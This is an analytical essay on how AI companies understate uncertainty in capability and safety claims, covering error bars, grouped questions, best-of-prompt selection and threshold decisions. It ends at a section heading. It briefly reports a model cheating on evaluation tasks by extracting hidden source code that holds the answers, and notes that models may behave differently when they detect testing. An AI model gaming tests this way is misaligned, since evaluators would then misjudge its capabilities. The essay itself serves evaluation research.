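# Incentives to Understate Uncertainty in Frontier AI Safety and Capability Claims

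## What AI companies claim about their models, and where the uncertainty lies

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, publish claims about what each new model can do and how dangerous it is. These claims rest on tests that leave room for doubt. A claim understates its uncertainty when its stated range is narrower, or its stated confidence higher, than the evidence justifies. A company can do this without writing anything false, for example by reporting a score without its error bar. Companies often have something to gain from sounding sure, so incentives may contribute to understated uncertainty, but there are also several more ordinary possible explanations.

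### The documents, and the decisions that rest on them

A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests. It is also called a model card, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses both names. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It describes many in-house teams and outside evaluators (organisations other than the developer that test a model or review a company's risk claims) working under intense time pressure to meet aggressive commercial schedules. The resulting cards often omit basic details of method.

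A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to hold back very capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework uses two levels, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary, has a comparable table of thresholds. One is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

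The third and newest kind of document is the risk report, in which a company makes a case for how much catastrophic risk all its models pose. Anthropic made these reports part of its policy in February 2026 and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed to publishing one every three to six months.

The conclusions in these documents affect decisions by both companies and governments. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for launch. Both work from an internal report, and the public gets a summary of it. Findings about capability thresholds also affect how the company handles a model internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypted model files, used universal monitoring and initially restricted internal use because it found that Astra might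 be Critical in cybersecurity. Governments act on capability claims too. OpenAI showed the US government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before their launch in June 2026, and at the government's request began with a limited preview for a small group of partners.

### Sampling error, systematic error and calibration

ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide to reporting test results, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. Those questions stand in for the many similar ones a tester could have asked, and a different hundred might have given 79 or 86. This variation is sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of questions, runs or people. Its typical size is the standard error, here about 3.8 percentage points.

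A 95% interval expresses the scatter as a range, here 74% to 89%. If the method's assumptions hold, intervals built this way over many tests will contain the true value 95% of the time. ISED Canada points out that if a second model scores 87 on the same test, there may therefore be no statistical reason to think it is better than the first.

Systematic error is error that more questions of the same kind would not remove. For example, testers often use one AI model to grade another, and the grader may make consistent mistakes. If it rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that actually gets 90% right will score about 81%. Raising the number of questions from 100 to 10,000 would narrow the confidence interval around 81% but would not bring the score closer to 90%.

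A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. If they give a 90% chance of rain on 100 different days, it should rain on about 90 of them. If it rains on only 70, they were overconfident. Checking calibration requires both stated probabilities and known outcomes. A statement like "the model does not reach our threshold" gives no probability, and the outcome may never become clear, so nobody can use it to check how well calibrated the company is.

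### One claim from test to headline

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research (METR, 2026). How METR reached that conclusion is unusually well documented.

METR gave Sol a suite of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also influence how much a model cheats, so some of the uncertainty arose before anyone had computed a score.

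To get a score, METR had to decide what a cheating attempt counts as.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

The 95% interval in the first row spans a factor of eight, but changing the rule moves the estimate by a factor of more than twenty. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would greatly overestimate how much METR knew. METR published all three figures and wrote that it considered none of them a robust measurement.

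The next step was to compare the result with a threshold, OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The test result is expressed in hours of human work, but the question was whether a model could automate AI research, so someone has to judge how many hours would be enough. Numerical thresholds can also be unreliable. For one biology test of Astra, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 human experts, so the scores of one or two experts determine it.

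METR based its written judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the time horizon. It inferred that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet the Critical threshold. The inference seems sensible, but it is a different kind of evidence from a measurement, and METR attached no probability to it.

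In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI summarised METR's work in one paragraph. The summary included METR's warning that the measurement was not robust and its conclusion about automated research, but omitted all three estimates and both intervals. Readers of the card therefore could not tell whether "not robust" meant off by a quarter or by a factor of twenty. OpenAI also added its own interpretation, that the cheating may reflect training meant to make the model more persistent.

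R&D World, the last to report the results, conveyed the uncertainty better than the system card did. It printed all three estimates along with the very wide interval around the middle one. Uncertainty can therefore be preserved from the original estimates through to press coverage if people choose to report it.

Uncertainty stated in a detailed report can disappear from shorter accounts, which can make a model seem more dangerous as well as safer. In the cybersecurity chapter of the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that it "believes" the model meets the Critical threshold, which concerns attacks on hardened real-world systems. The evidence was strong but mixed. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra build working exploits against a hardened operating system and the official release of a browser, but the security firm Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's short public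 version, *Safety overview* (2026), says that Astra "meets our Critical threshold", and the headline of Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) repeated the claim. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

### Four ways to understate uncertainty

The same few omissions turn up again and again in these documents.

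- A company gives no range. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, and OpenAI described this as below its indicative threshold for High capability. The text gives neither a range nor the value of the threshold. A score of 78.05% is what 32 successes out of 41 would produce, and for that result a standard 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%. Whether the threshold falls inside that interval is exactly what a reader would want to know. OpenAI prints 95% intervals for several other tests in the same card, so the practice is hardly foreign to it.

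- The range covers only sampling error. Another of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra refused many of them. It scored 63.33% if refusals count as failures and 90.00% if they count as successes. Sampling error alone would give intervals of roughly 51% to 74% for the lower score and 80% to 95% for the higher one. These don't even touch, so either interval, printed alone, would have hidden the larger source of doubt. OpenAI reported both scores and took the cautious reading.

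- A yes-or-no verdict replaces the range. On a 108-question test about fixing laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as successes, against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI's verdict was "below". That is true of the scores. For the model's underlying ability it is less certain, since a rough 95% interval around the higher figure extends up to about the threshold itself. (Little hung on it this time, because Astra exceeded the thresholds on three other tests and OpenAI treated it as High anyway.) In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but it added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The verdict on its own would have conveyed none of that.

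- A word replaces a number. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the company rated the model's alignment risk, meaning the risk that the model itself acts against human intentions, as "very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". How much higher, the rating leaves open. That same month Anthropic corrected the summary of another system card, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. With no number behind either word, an outsider can't tell whether the mistake was trivial or a factor of ten.

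These omissions can accumulate. Someone computes an interval that ignores systematic error, someone else reduces it to "below threshold", and whoever writes the executive summary reduces several such verdicts to one adjective. Each person may have accurately represented the document they were working from.

### When a narrow range is justified

Confident claims are justified when the evidence is strong. OpenAI reports that in tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a gap nearly six times its standard error. Unless a flaw in the test favoured one model, it is accurate to say flatly that Astra did better on this kind of challenge, and hedging would mislead readers by overstating the uncertainty. If a company answered every question with "we cannot rule it out", regulators and customers would have nothing to act on.

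An interval can be too narrow even if nobody wanted it narrow. Deadlines are an obvious possible cause, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that time pressure raises the risk of errors and misjudgments. They also recommend leaving out details that could help someone build a weapon, so some gaps in a system card are there for good reason. The field is also young. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, so two honest teams can disagree about which errors a range should include. People are also often overconfident even when they have nothing at stake.

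Missing error bars alone don't show that incentives are to blame. If carelessness were the whole explanation, companies would omit ranges from unwelcome results about as often as from welcome ones, and their mistakes would fall on both sides of the truth. An incentive should produce a bias toward whichever answer costs the company less or makes it look better.

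## How error bars on test scores come out too narrow

The formula for the error bar on a test score rests on assumptions about the questions and about how the tester arrived at the score. When one of these assumptions fails, the error bar is usually too narrow. For several of these failures, anyone can calculate how much uncertainty the error bar on a single score leaves out.

### The basic calculation

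Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. For a proportion p measured on n independent questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 60% plus or minus 9.6 points, or 50.4% to 69.6%. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

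Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this calculation for people who test language models. Miller, an Anthropic researcher, treats the test questions as a random draw from an infinite pool of similar questions, so the interval describes the model's accuracy on the whole pool. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a report by the US standards agency, calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on these exact 100 questions. The simple formula gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and the only remaining noise is the model's inconsistency between runs. Safety claims, such as those about bioweapons, are about generalized accuracy, so they need the wider interval.

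Counting repeated answers as separate questions can easily make an error bar too narrow. Suppose a tester asks each of the 100 questions ten times and then enters n = 1,000 into the standard error formula. Miller warns against this because ten answers to one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence about the pool of questions. In Miller's illustrative case, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, the correct standard error after ten rounds is 3.2 points, but the pooled formula gives 1.6. Repetition averages away only the model's own randomness, so in this case it can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

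Some testers remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. Every run then tends to give the same answer. Miller advises against this too, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. In one of Miller's examples, the change raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, so every run gives the same score, but that score is too high for the model as people normally use it.

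### Questions that come in groups

Many tests contain several questions about one passage of text, or several variants of one problem. A model that understands the passage will tend to get all its questions right, so each extra question adds less information than a fresh one would. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The variance triples and the standard error grows by √3, from 4.9 to 8.5 points. The 95% interval around our 60% becomes plus or minus 16.6 points, from about 43% to 77%. The 100 questions are worth about 33 independent ones.

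A correlation of 0.5 is not an extreme assumption. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models with and without adjusting for the grouping of questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times the unadjusted one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in many languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

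The most direct evidence of how reusing question templates affects published intervals comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026). Qiu had a small maths model answer problems from GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school maths template, and then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems to measure how much the score varied. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set had ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was the same width in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

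Grouping distorts error bars much less on SWE-bench Verified, which draws its 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories. Across 129 submitted systems, Qiu found a typical correlation of only about 0.03 between results on tasks from the same repository. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation by about a quarter. Because the effect of grouping varies by test, an outsider can't guess the correction from the number of questions alone. Miller recommends printing the number of groups next to the number of questions, which takes one extra column.

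The usual correction, a clustered standard error, estimates the correlation from the test itself, which requires many groups. Qiu tried a similar method that resamples whole groups, but with ten templates its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. When all 40 coding tasks came from a single repository, coverage was zero because there was only one group to resample. Taking the correlation from earlier results on similar questions restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for ordinary one-attempt scores, but coverage was well short of 95% when Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

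### When the model fails every time

Tests for dangerous capabilities often end with a model that never succeeds. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, p is zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, single out this collapse as a plain sign that the formula breaks down on small tests. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the 1.96.)

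If the true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. A score of 0 out of 20 is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. At that rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the upper bound below 1%.

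The formula's error is smaller for scores away from 0% and 100%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The standard 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that gives sensible results near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 0 out of 20, both give an upper limit of about 16%, which is higher than 14% because these intervals are two-sided. For 60 out of 100, Wilson gives 50.2% to 69.1%, almost the same as the simple formula.

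### Reporting the best of several attempts

Suppose a team tries ten prompts, and the model's true accuracy is 60% with each of them. The measured scores will still vary, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a team that reports only its best prompt should expect to report about 67.5%, a gain of 7.5 points from luck alone.

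Adding the usual error bar to the best score doesn't fix this. The 95% interval around the best of ten scores will lie entirely above the true value about 22% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. These figures apply when each prompt is tested on its own questions. If all ten prompts are tested on the same 100 questions, their scores are correlated, and at a correlation of 0.5 the expected gain falls to about 5.3 points.

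Testers have good reason to search for the best prompt in a safety test, since an attacker would do the same. But the score they use to pick the best prompt is a biased estimate of how well that prompt works. They can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring it on another. If they don't, readers need to know how many variants they tried. The same problem arises when leaderboards let companies enter several versions of a model, and when analysts run several analyses on one dataset.

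### What the formulas leave out

The problems described so far involve sampling error or distortions of it. Systematic error is harder to deal with because there is no general formula for it. Seryakov, a former CERN physicist, makes this point in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, as an extension of Miller's paper. Seryakov asked a small Llama model to play a hand of poker and varied only the opponent's name. With one male and one female name, the model appeared sexist. With ten names, the effect turned out to depend on the particular name rather than on sex. When Seryakov raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the bias moved to different names. Each name had 400 runs, so too little data was not the problem. The experiment covered only one small model and one poker hand, but the conclusion changed each time Seryakov varied something that should not have mattered.

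Seryakov advises varying such choices deliberately and reporting the resulting spread as a second uncertainty. If reasonable changes to the prompt moved our 60% by 8 points either way, and we treated that spread and the sampling error as independent, the combined margin of error would be about 12.5 points instead of 9.6. Even with 10,000 questions, it would still be about 8.

Besides prompts, testers choose which tools the model has and how much computing time it gets per question, and these choices also affect scores. In tests of dangerous capabilities, errors in these choices mostly make scores too low, because a tester who prompts badly or withholds a useful tool will measure less than the model can do. Such errors take the least effort to make, and they make the model look safer.

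The format of a test can also hide differences between models. In spring 2025 OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to troubleshoot laboratory problems. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version was saturated, meaning that both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. If so, adding more questions in the easier format would have narrowed the error bars without revealing the difference between the models.

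Testers defend AI graders by showing that their marks agree closely with human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems and counted how often a biased grader produced a statistically significant difference. For marks on a five-point scale, these false positives were most frequent when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range that researchers call almost perfect. The rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. This is plausibly because even a small consistent bias looks statistically convincing when a grader has little random noise. For right-or-wrong marks, higher agreement reduced false positives but didn't eliminate them.

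Grading error has the best fix of the systematic errors described here. In prediction-powered inference, humans mark a random sample of the answers, and the method uses that sample to estimate the AI grader's bias and correct the whole result. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human marks. The corrected interval is rightly wider than the one from the raw AI marks.

Contamination pushes scores up. If a model saw the test questions during training, a high score may reflect memory. This is hard to rule out because many tests reuse old material. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced AI benchmarks and found that 38.2% reused earlier benchmarks or human exams.

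A test can also measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Repeating such a test will not expose the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time while missing much of what it is supposed to cover. A model may also behave differently than in ordinary use if it detects signs that it is being tested.

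### How often testers omit the error bars

Bean and colleagues also provide the best-known figure on how often benchmark papers report uncertainty. Their 29 expert reviewers screened 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept 445 benchmark papers. Of these, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' judgements were only moderately consistent (a second reading of 46 papers gave an agreement score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect), so I would treat the percentage as approximate, but no plausible correction would raise it above 50%.

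Most of these authors had no model to sell, so commercial motives can't explain the whole pattern. Custom seems to be a large part of the explanation. Researchers looking for harm leave out the uncertainty too. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

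The evidence on company documents is thinner. Reed and colleagues compared three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published later that year. One of its 28 criteria is reporting uncertainty measures and the number of test runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it left out the scores of human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores without labelled intervals. A reader needs both the human scores and the intervals to judge whether a model had really overtaken the experts.

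Reed and colleagues then added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six chemistry and biology results. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Reed and colleagues compared only three cards, all older than the standard, and chose companies that already disclosed more than most. Their comparison therefore can't show how common missing intervals are across the industry or in cards from 2026. The Astra card, with its mixed practice, is only one example from that year.

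Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for *Evaluation Cards*, a much larger survey. They found that 96.5% of the results were missing at least one basic test setting that readers need to reproduce a score, such as the temperature or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and test, the outside parties gave 16.6% of the settings and the developers gave 0.0%. The gap is consistent with developers having less reason to invite checking, though the outside parties also left out most settings. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. A single organisation's error bar would usually not include this disagreement.

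Even when laboratories draw error bars, readers may misread them. In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo observes that the bars on their charts almost always show one standard error each way. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time and is about half as long as a 95% interval. For our 60% score, it would run from 55% to 65%. If two such bars just fail to overlap, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time, assuming the scores are independent and equally precise. Many readers would take that gap as proof that one model is better.

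Error bars are often unlabelled or vaguely labelled. Arawjo found that Scale AI, which runs model leaderboards, labelled its plus-or-minus figure only as a "range". Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they were standard errors or intervals. If the phrase means that Anthropic resampled the answers but kept the problems fixed, the bars describe accuracy on that set of problems and leave out the uncertainty from which problems were chosen. METR was the only organisation Arawjo came across that plotted labelled 95% intervals, and it drew them so faintly that they were hard to see. These are one researcher's examples, not a systematic survey, but anyone can check them against the charts.

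### Where the statisticians disagree

Miller, Bowyer and colleagues, and Arawjo all want error bars on every score. They recommend different methods for computing them.

| Situation | Miller | Bowyer and colleagues | Arawjo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score on a small test | Standard formula | Wilson or Bayesian interval | Wilson interval |
| Questions in groups | Clustered standard error | Bayesian model of the groups | No specific advice |
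| Two models, same questions | Standard formula on the paired differences | Bayesian paired interval | Bonett–Price interval for right-or-wrong scores |

Miller's formulas assume a large number of questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. That figure comes from a worked example in which a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. The example miscalculates the variance of the difference, which is 1/12, not 1/9, with the correlation Miller states. Correcting this lowers the requirement from 969 questions to about 730. The example also assumes that scores have no run-to-run noise. If each model answers every question once and is marked right or wrong, Miller's formula gives about 3,600.

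Bowyer and colleagues reply that the tests which matter most at the frontier are small, because expert-written questions are expensive. The Astra card's tests with 41, 60 and 108 questions are examples. They also disagree with Miller about grouped questions. In their simulations of small tests, only a Bayesian model of the groups reached its stated coverage, while the standard and clustered formulas fell short. The comparison somewhat favored the Bayesian model, which made the same assumptions that had generated the simulated data. When they repeated the experiments with mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the standard ones.

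Arawjo's simulations, which also use samples of real benchmark results, support the Wilson interval but not the Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions. The Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted version of the standard formula, had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms than the Bayesian method, which deteriorated above about 125 questions. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which testers make by resampling their own data, on tests with fewer than 100 questions. Nearly all the bootstrap versions Arawjo tried gave intervals that were too narrow.

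A NIST report recommends considering mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability. On results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, which testers can only partly check. If those assumptions are wrong, the interval could be too narrow, and fewer readers would be able to tell.

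For a middling score on 100 independent questions, choosing the Wilson formula over the standard one moves the ends of the interval by half a point or less. If the questions instead come in related groups of five, ignoring the grouping moves the ends by seven points, and picking the best of ten prompts can move the score itself by about as much. A company could avoid most of the calculable errors by using Miller's simplest formula, accounting for related questions and disclosing how many variants it tried. However, the standard formula fails completely for scores at or near zero, which include many of the most reassuring safety results.

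NIST has also drafted general guidance on running and reporting automated benchmarks. It announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, writing that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The guidance is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, though NIST's AI centre expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation.

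## How thresholds and risk ratings hide the range behind them

Under safety frameworks, a company adds stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold. To decide whether it has, somebody must turn a score with an error bar into a yes or a no.

A yes-or-no verdict isn't a mistake in itself, because the company has to decide whether to add the safeguards. But the range should influence that decision, and readers who see only the verdict can't tell whether it did.

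### How halving the uncertainty can reverse a decision

Suppose a framework requires safeguards once a model reaches 50 on some scale of dangerous capability, and the company's estimate for a new model is 40. Someone who compares only these two numbers will conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, but the chance that it has depends on the uncertainty around the estimate. If that uncertainty follows a normal curve, the chance is 16% with a standard deviation of 10 and 2% with a standard deviation of 5.

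Whether 16% is too much depends on the costs of the two possible errors. A false alarm means adding safeguards that the model didn't need. For example, Anthropic expects the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1 to block some harmless requests, because it chose a wide safety margin. A miss means leaving a dangerous model without safeguards. Call the cost of a false alarm F, the cost of a miss M, and the chance that the model has crossed p. Adding safeguards then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving them off has an expected cost of pM. Safeguards are worth adding when

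pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The company should add safeguards if the standard deviation is 10, since the 16% probability is above the cutoff, but not if it is 5, since the probability is then only 2%. Halving the stated uncertainty reverses the decision, even though the estimate and the threshold stay the same.

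The rule amounts to a safety margin. With a 10% cutoff, the company should act once its estimate comes within 1.28 standard deviations of the threshold. It should act at 37.2 or above if the standard deviation is 10, and at 43.6 or above if the standard deviation is 5.

A company can easily understate its uncertainty by leaving out systematic error, even if it miscalculates nothing. If the sampling error is 5 and the systematic error has a typical size of 8.7, the two combine to about 10, but a company that reports only the sampling error will give its uncertainty as 5.

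Doubt about where a threshold belongs makes a risk rating uncertain, just as doubt about the score does. In one Anthropic test, a model designs DNA fragments that could get past the screening at gene synthesis companies. In July 2026, Anthropic defined "high concern" as evading all screening methods for at least one pathogen. In September, it changed the definition to meeting all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on all methods, which is a much higher bar. Anthropic also doubts that the results reveal much about whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to retire the test.

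The cutoff falls as the harm gets worse. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1%, and a company with an estimate of 40 would have to reduce its standard deviation below 4.3 to justify going without safeguards. Reducing it from 10 to 5 would no longer be enough.

Understating uncertainty helps a developer avoid safeguards only when its central estimate is below the threshold. If the threshold is 50 and the estimate is 60, the chance of having crossed it is 84% with a standard deviation of 10 and 98% with a standard deviation of 5. Both are far above a 10% cutoff, so the developer gains nothing by narrowing the range. It might even gain by widening the range if decision-makers want proof of danger before they act, since someone who insists on 95% certainty would require safeguards at 98% but not at 84%. A company that wanted to avoid safeguards would therefore tend to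 sound certain when its scores are below a threshold and doubtful when they are above it. Its estimates might also cluster just under the threshold, as pollution readings in some audits cluster just under the legal limit.

### Adding safeguards when the answer is unclear

Companies do sometimes act when a model only might have crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. It also took precautions with Astra before it had settled whether the model was Critical in cybersecurity.

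The decision rule recommends this when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. This also counts against the idea that companies always resolve doubt in their own favour, since the safeguards cost them money and annoy customers.

"We cannot rule it out" conveys even less about the range than a score does. It is true whether the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is 5% or 60%. In its system cards for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes the weapons threshold that Opus 4 might have crossed. Yet Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts averaged 0.221, and passed the 0.80 mark on two long virology tasks. These tests don't directly measure how much the model would help a novice, but they suggest that the chance it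 has crossed the threshold is now well above the minimum needed to justify a precaution.

Anthropic says that once it has put the relevant safeguards in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. That's reasonable, since the answer would no longer change what it does. But the remaining risk then depends on how well the safeguards work, which is also uncertain. The August 2026 risk report revealed a serious gap in the safeguards, which no error bar on a capability test would have covered. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 did not run on these conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

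### What a flat "does not cross" can rest on

A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold for biology, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. In July Anthropic determined that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2. On automated tests, Opus 5 had done about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 stronger in biology, and the only head-to-head evidence it described in detail was a set of three runs.

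In each run, a model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs. In one it delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up on distinguishing the two proteins, and in the other it delivered nothing. If exactly one of the three runs was going to succeed, it would have been the Mythos run one time in three by chance. The runs are more informative than those odds suggest, because Anthropic could see how Opus 5 failed (it got stuck checking its own work). But the evidence is still weak, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not run the experiments at scale.

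Because of this comparison, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 an expanded set of biology safeguards and Opus 5 only the ordinary ones, even though it judged both models to be below CB-2.

Anthropic gathered more human evidence for Mythos 5.1, and the ratings behind its verdict varied widely. Experts rated how much the model helped them from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The median among biologists was 2, and nobody gave it a 4.

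An exercise with five teams was less reassuring. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI models, and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that, in this scenario, generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise. CB-2 concerns a similar question, but five teams working on a defensive problem can't settle it.

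Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that take an expert to catch. It described this view as held "with some uncertainty" but did not say how much, and it kept the expanded safeguards. The safeguards therefore allow for the possibility that the model crossed the threshold, even though the stated conclusion is that it did not.

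The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this kind of flexibility is now normal. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critical reading of the August report, predicts that AI companies will act as if a threshold has been crossed when a model is obviously dangerous, and will change or sidestep the threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. Mowshowitz approves of the recent decisions but wants companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. A company that follows its own judgement can account for uncertainty better than a fixed rule would, but outsiders can no longer check whether it kept its promise.

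### From thresholds to one-word ratings

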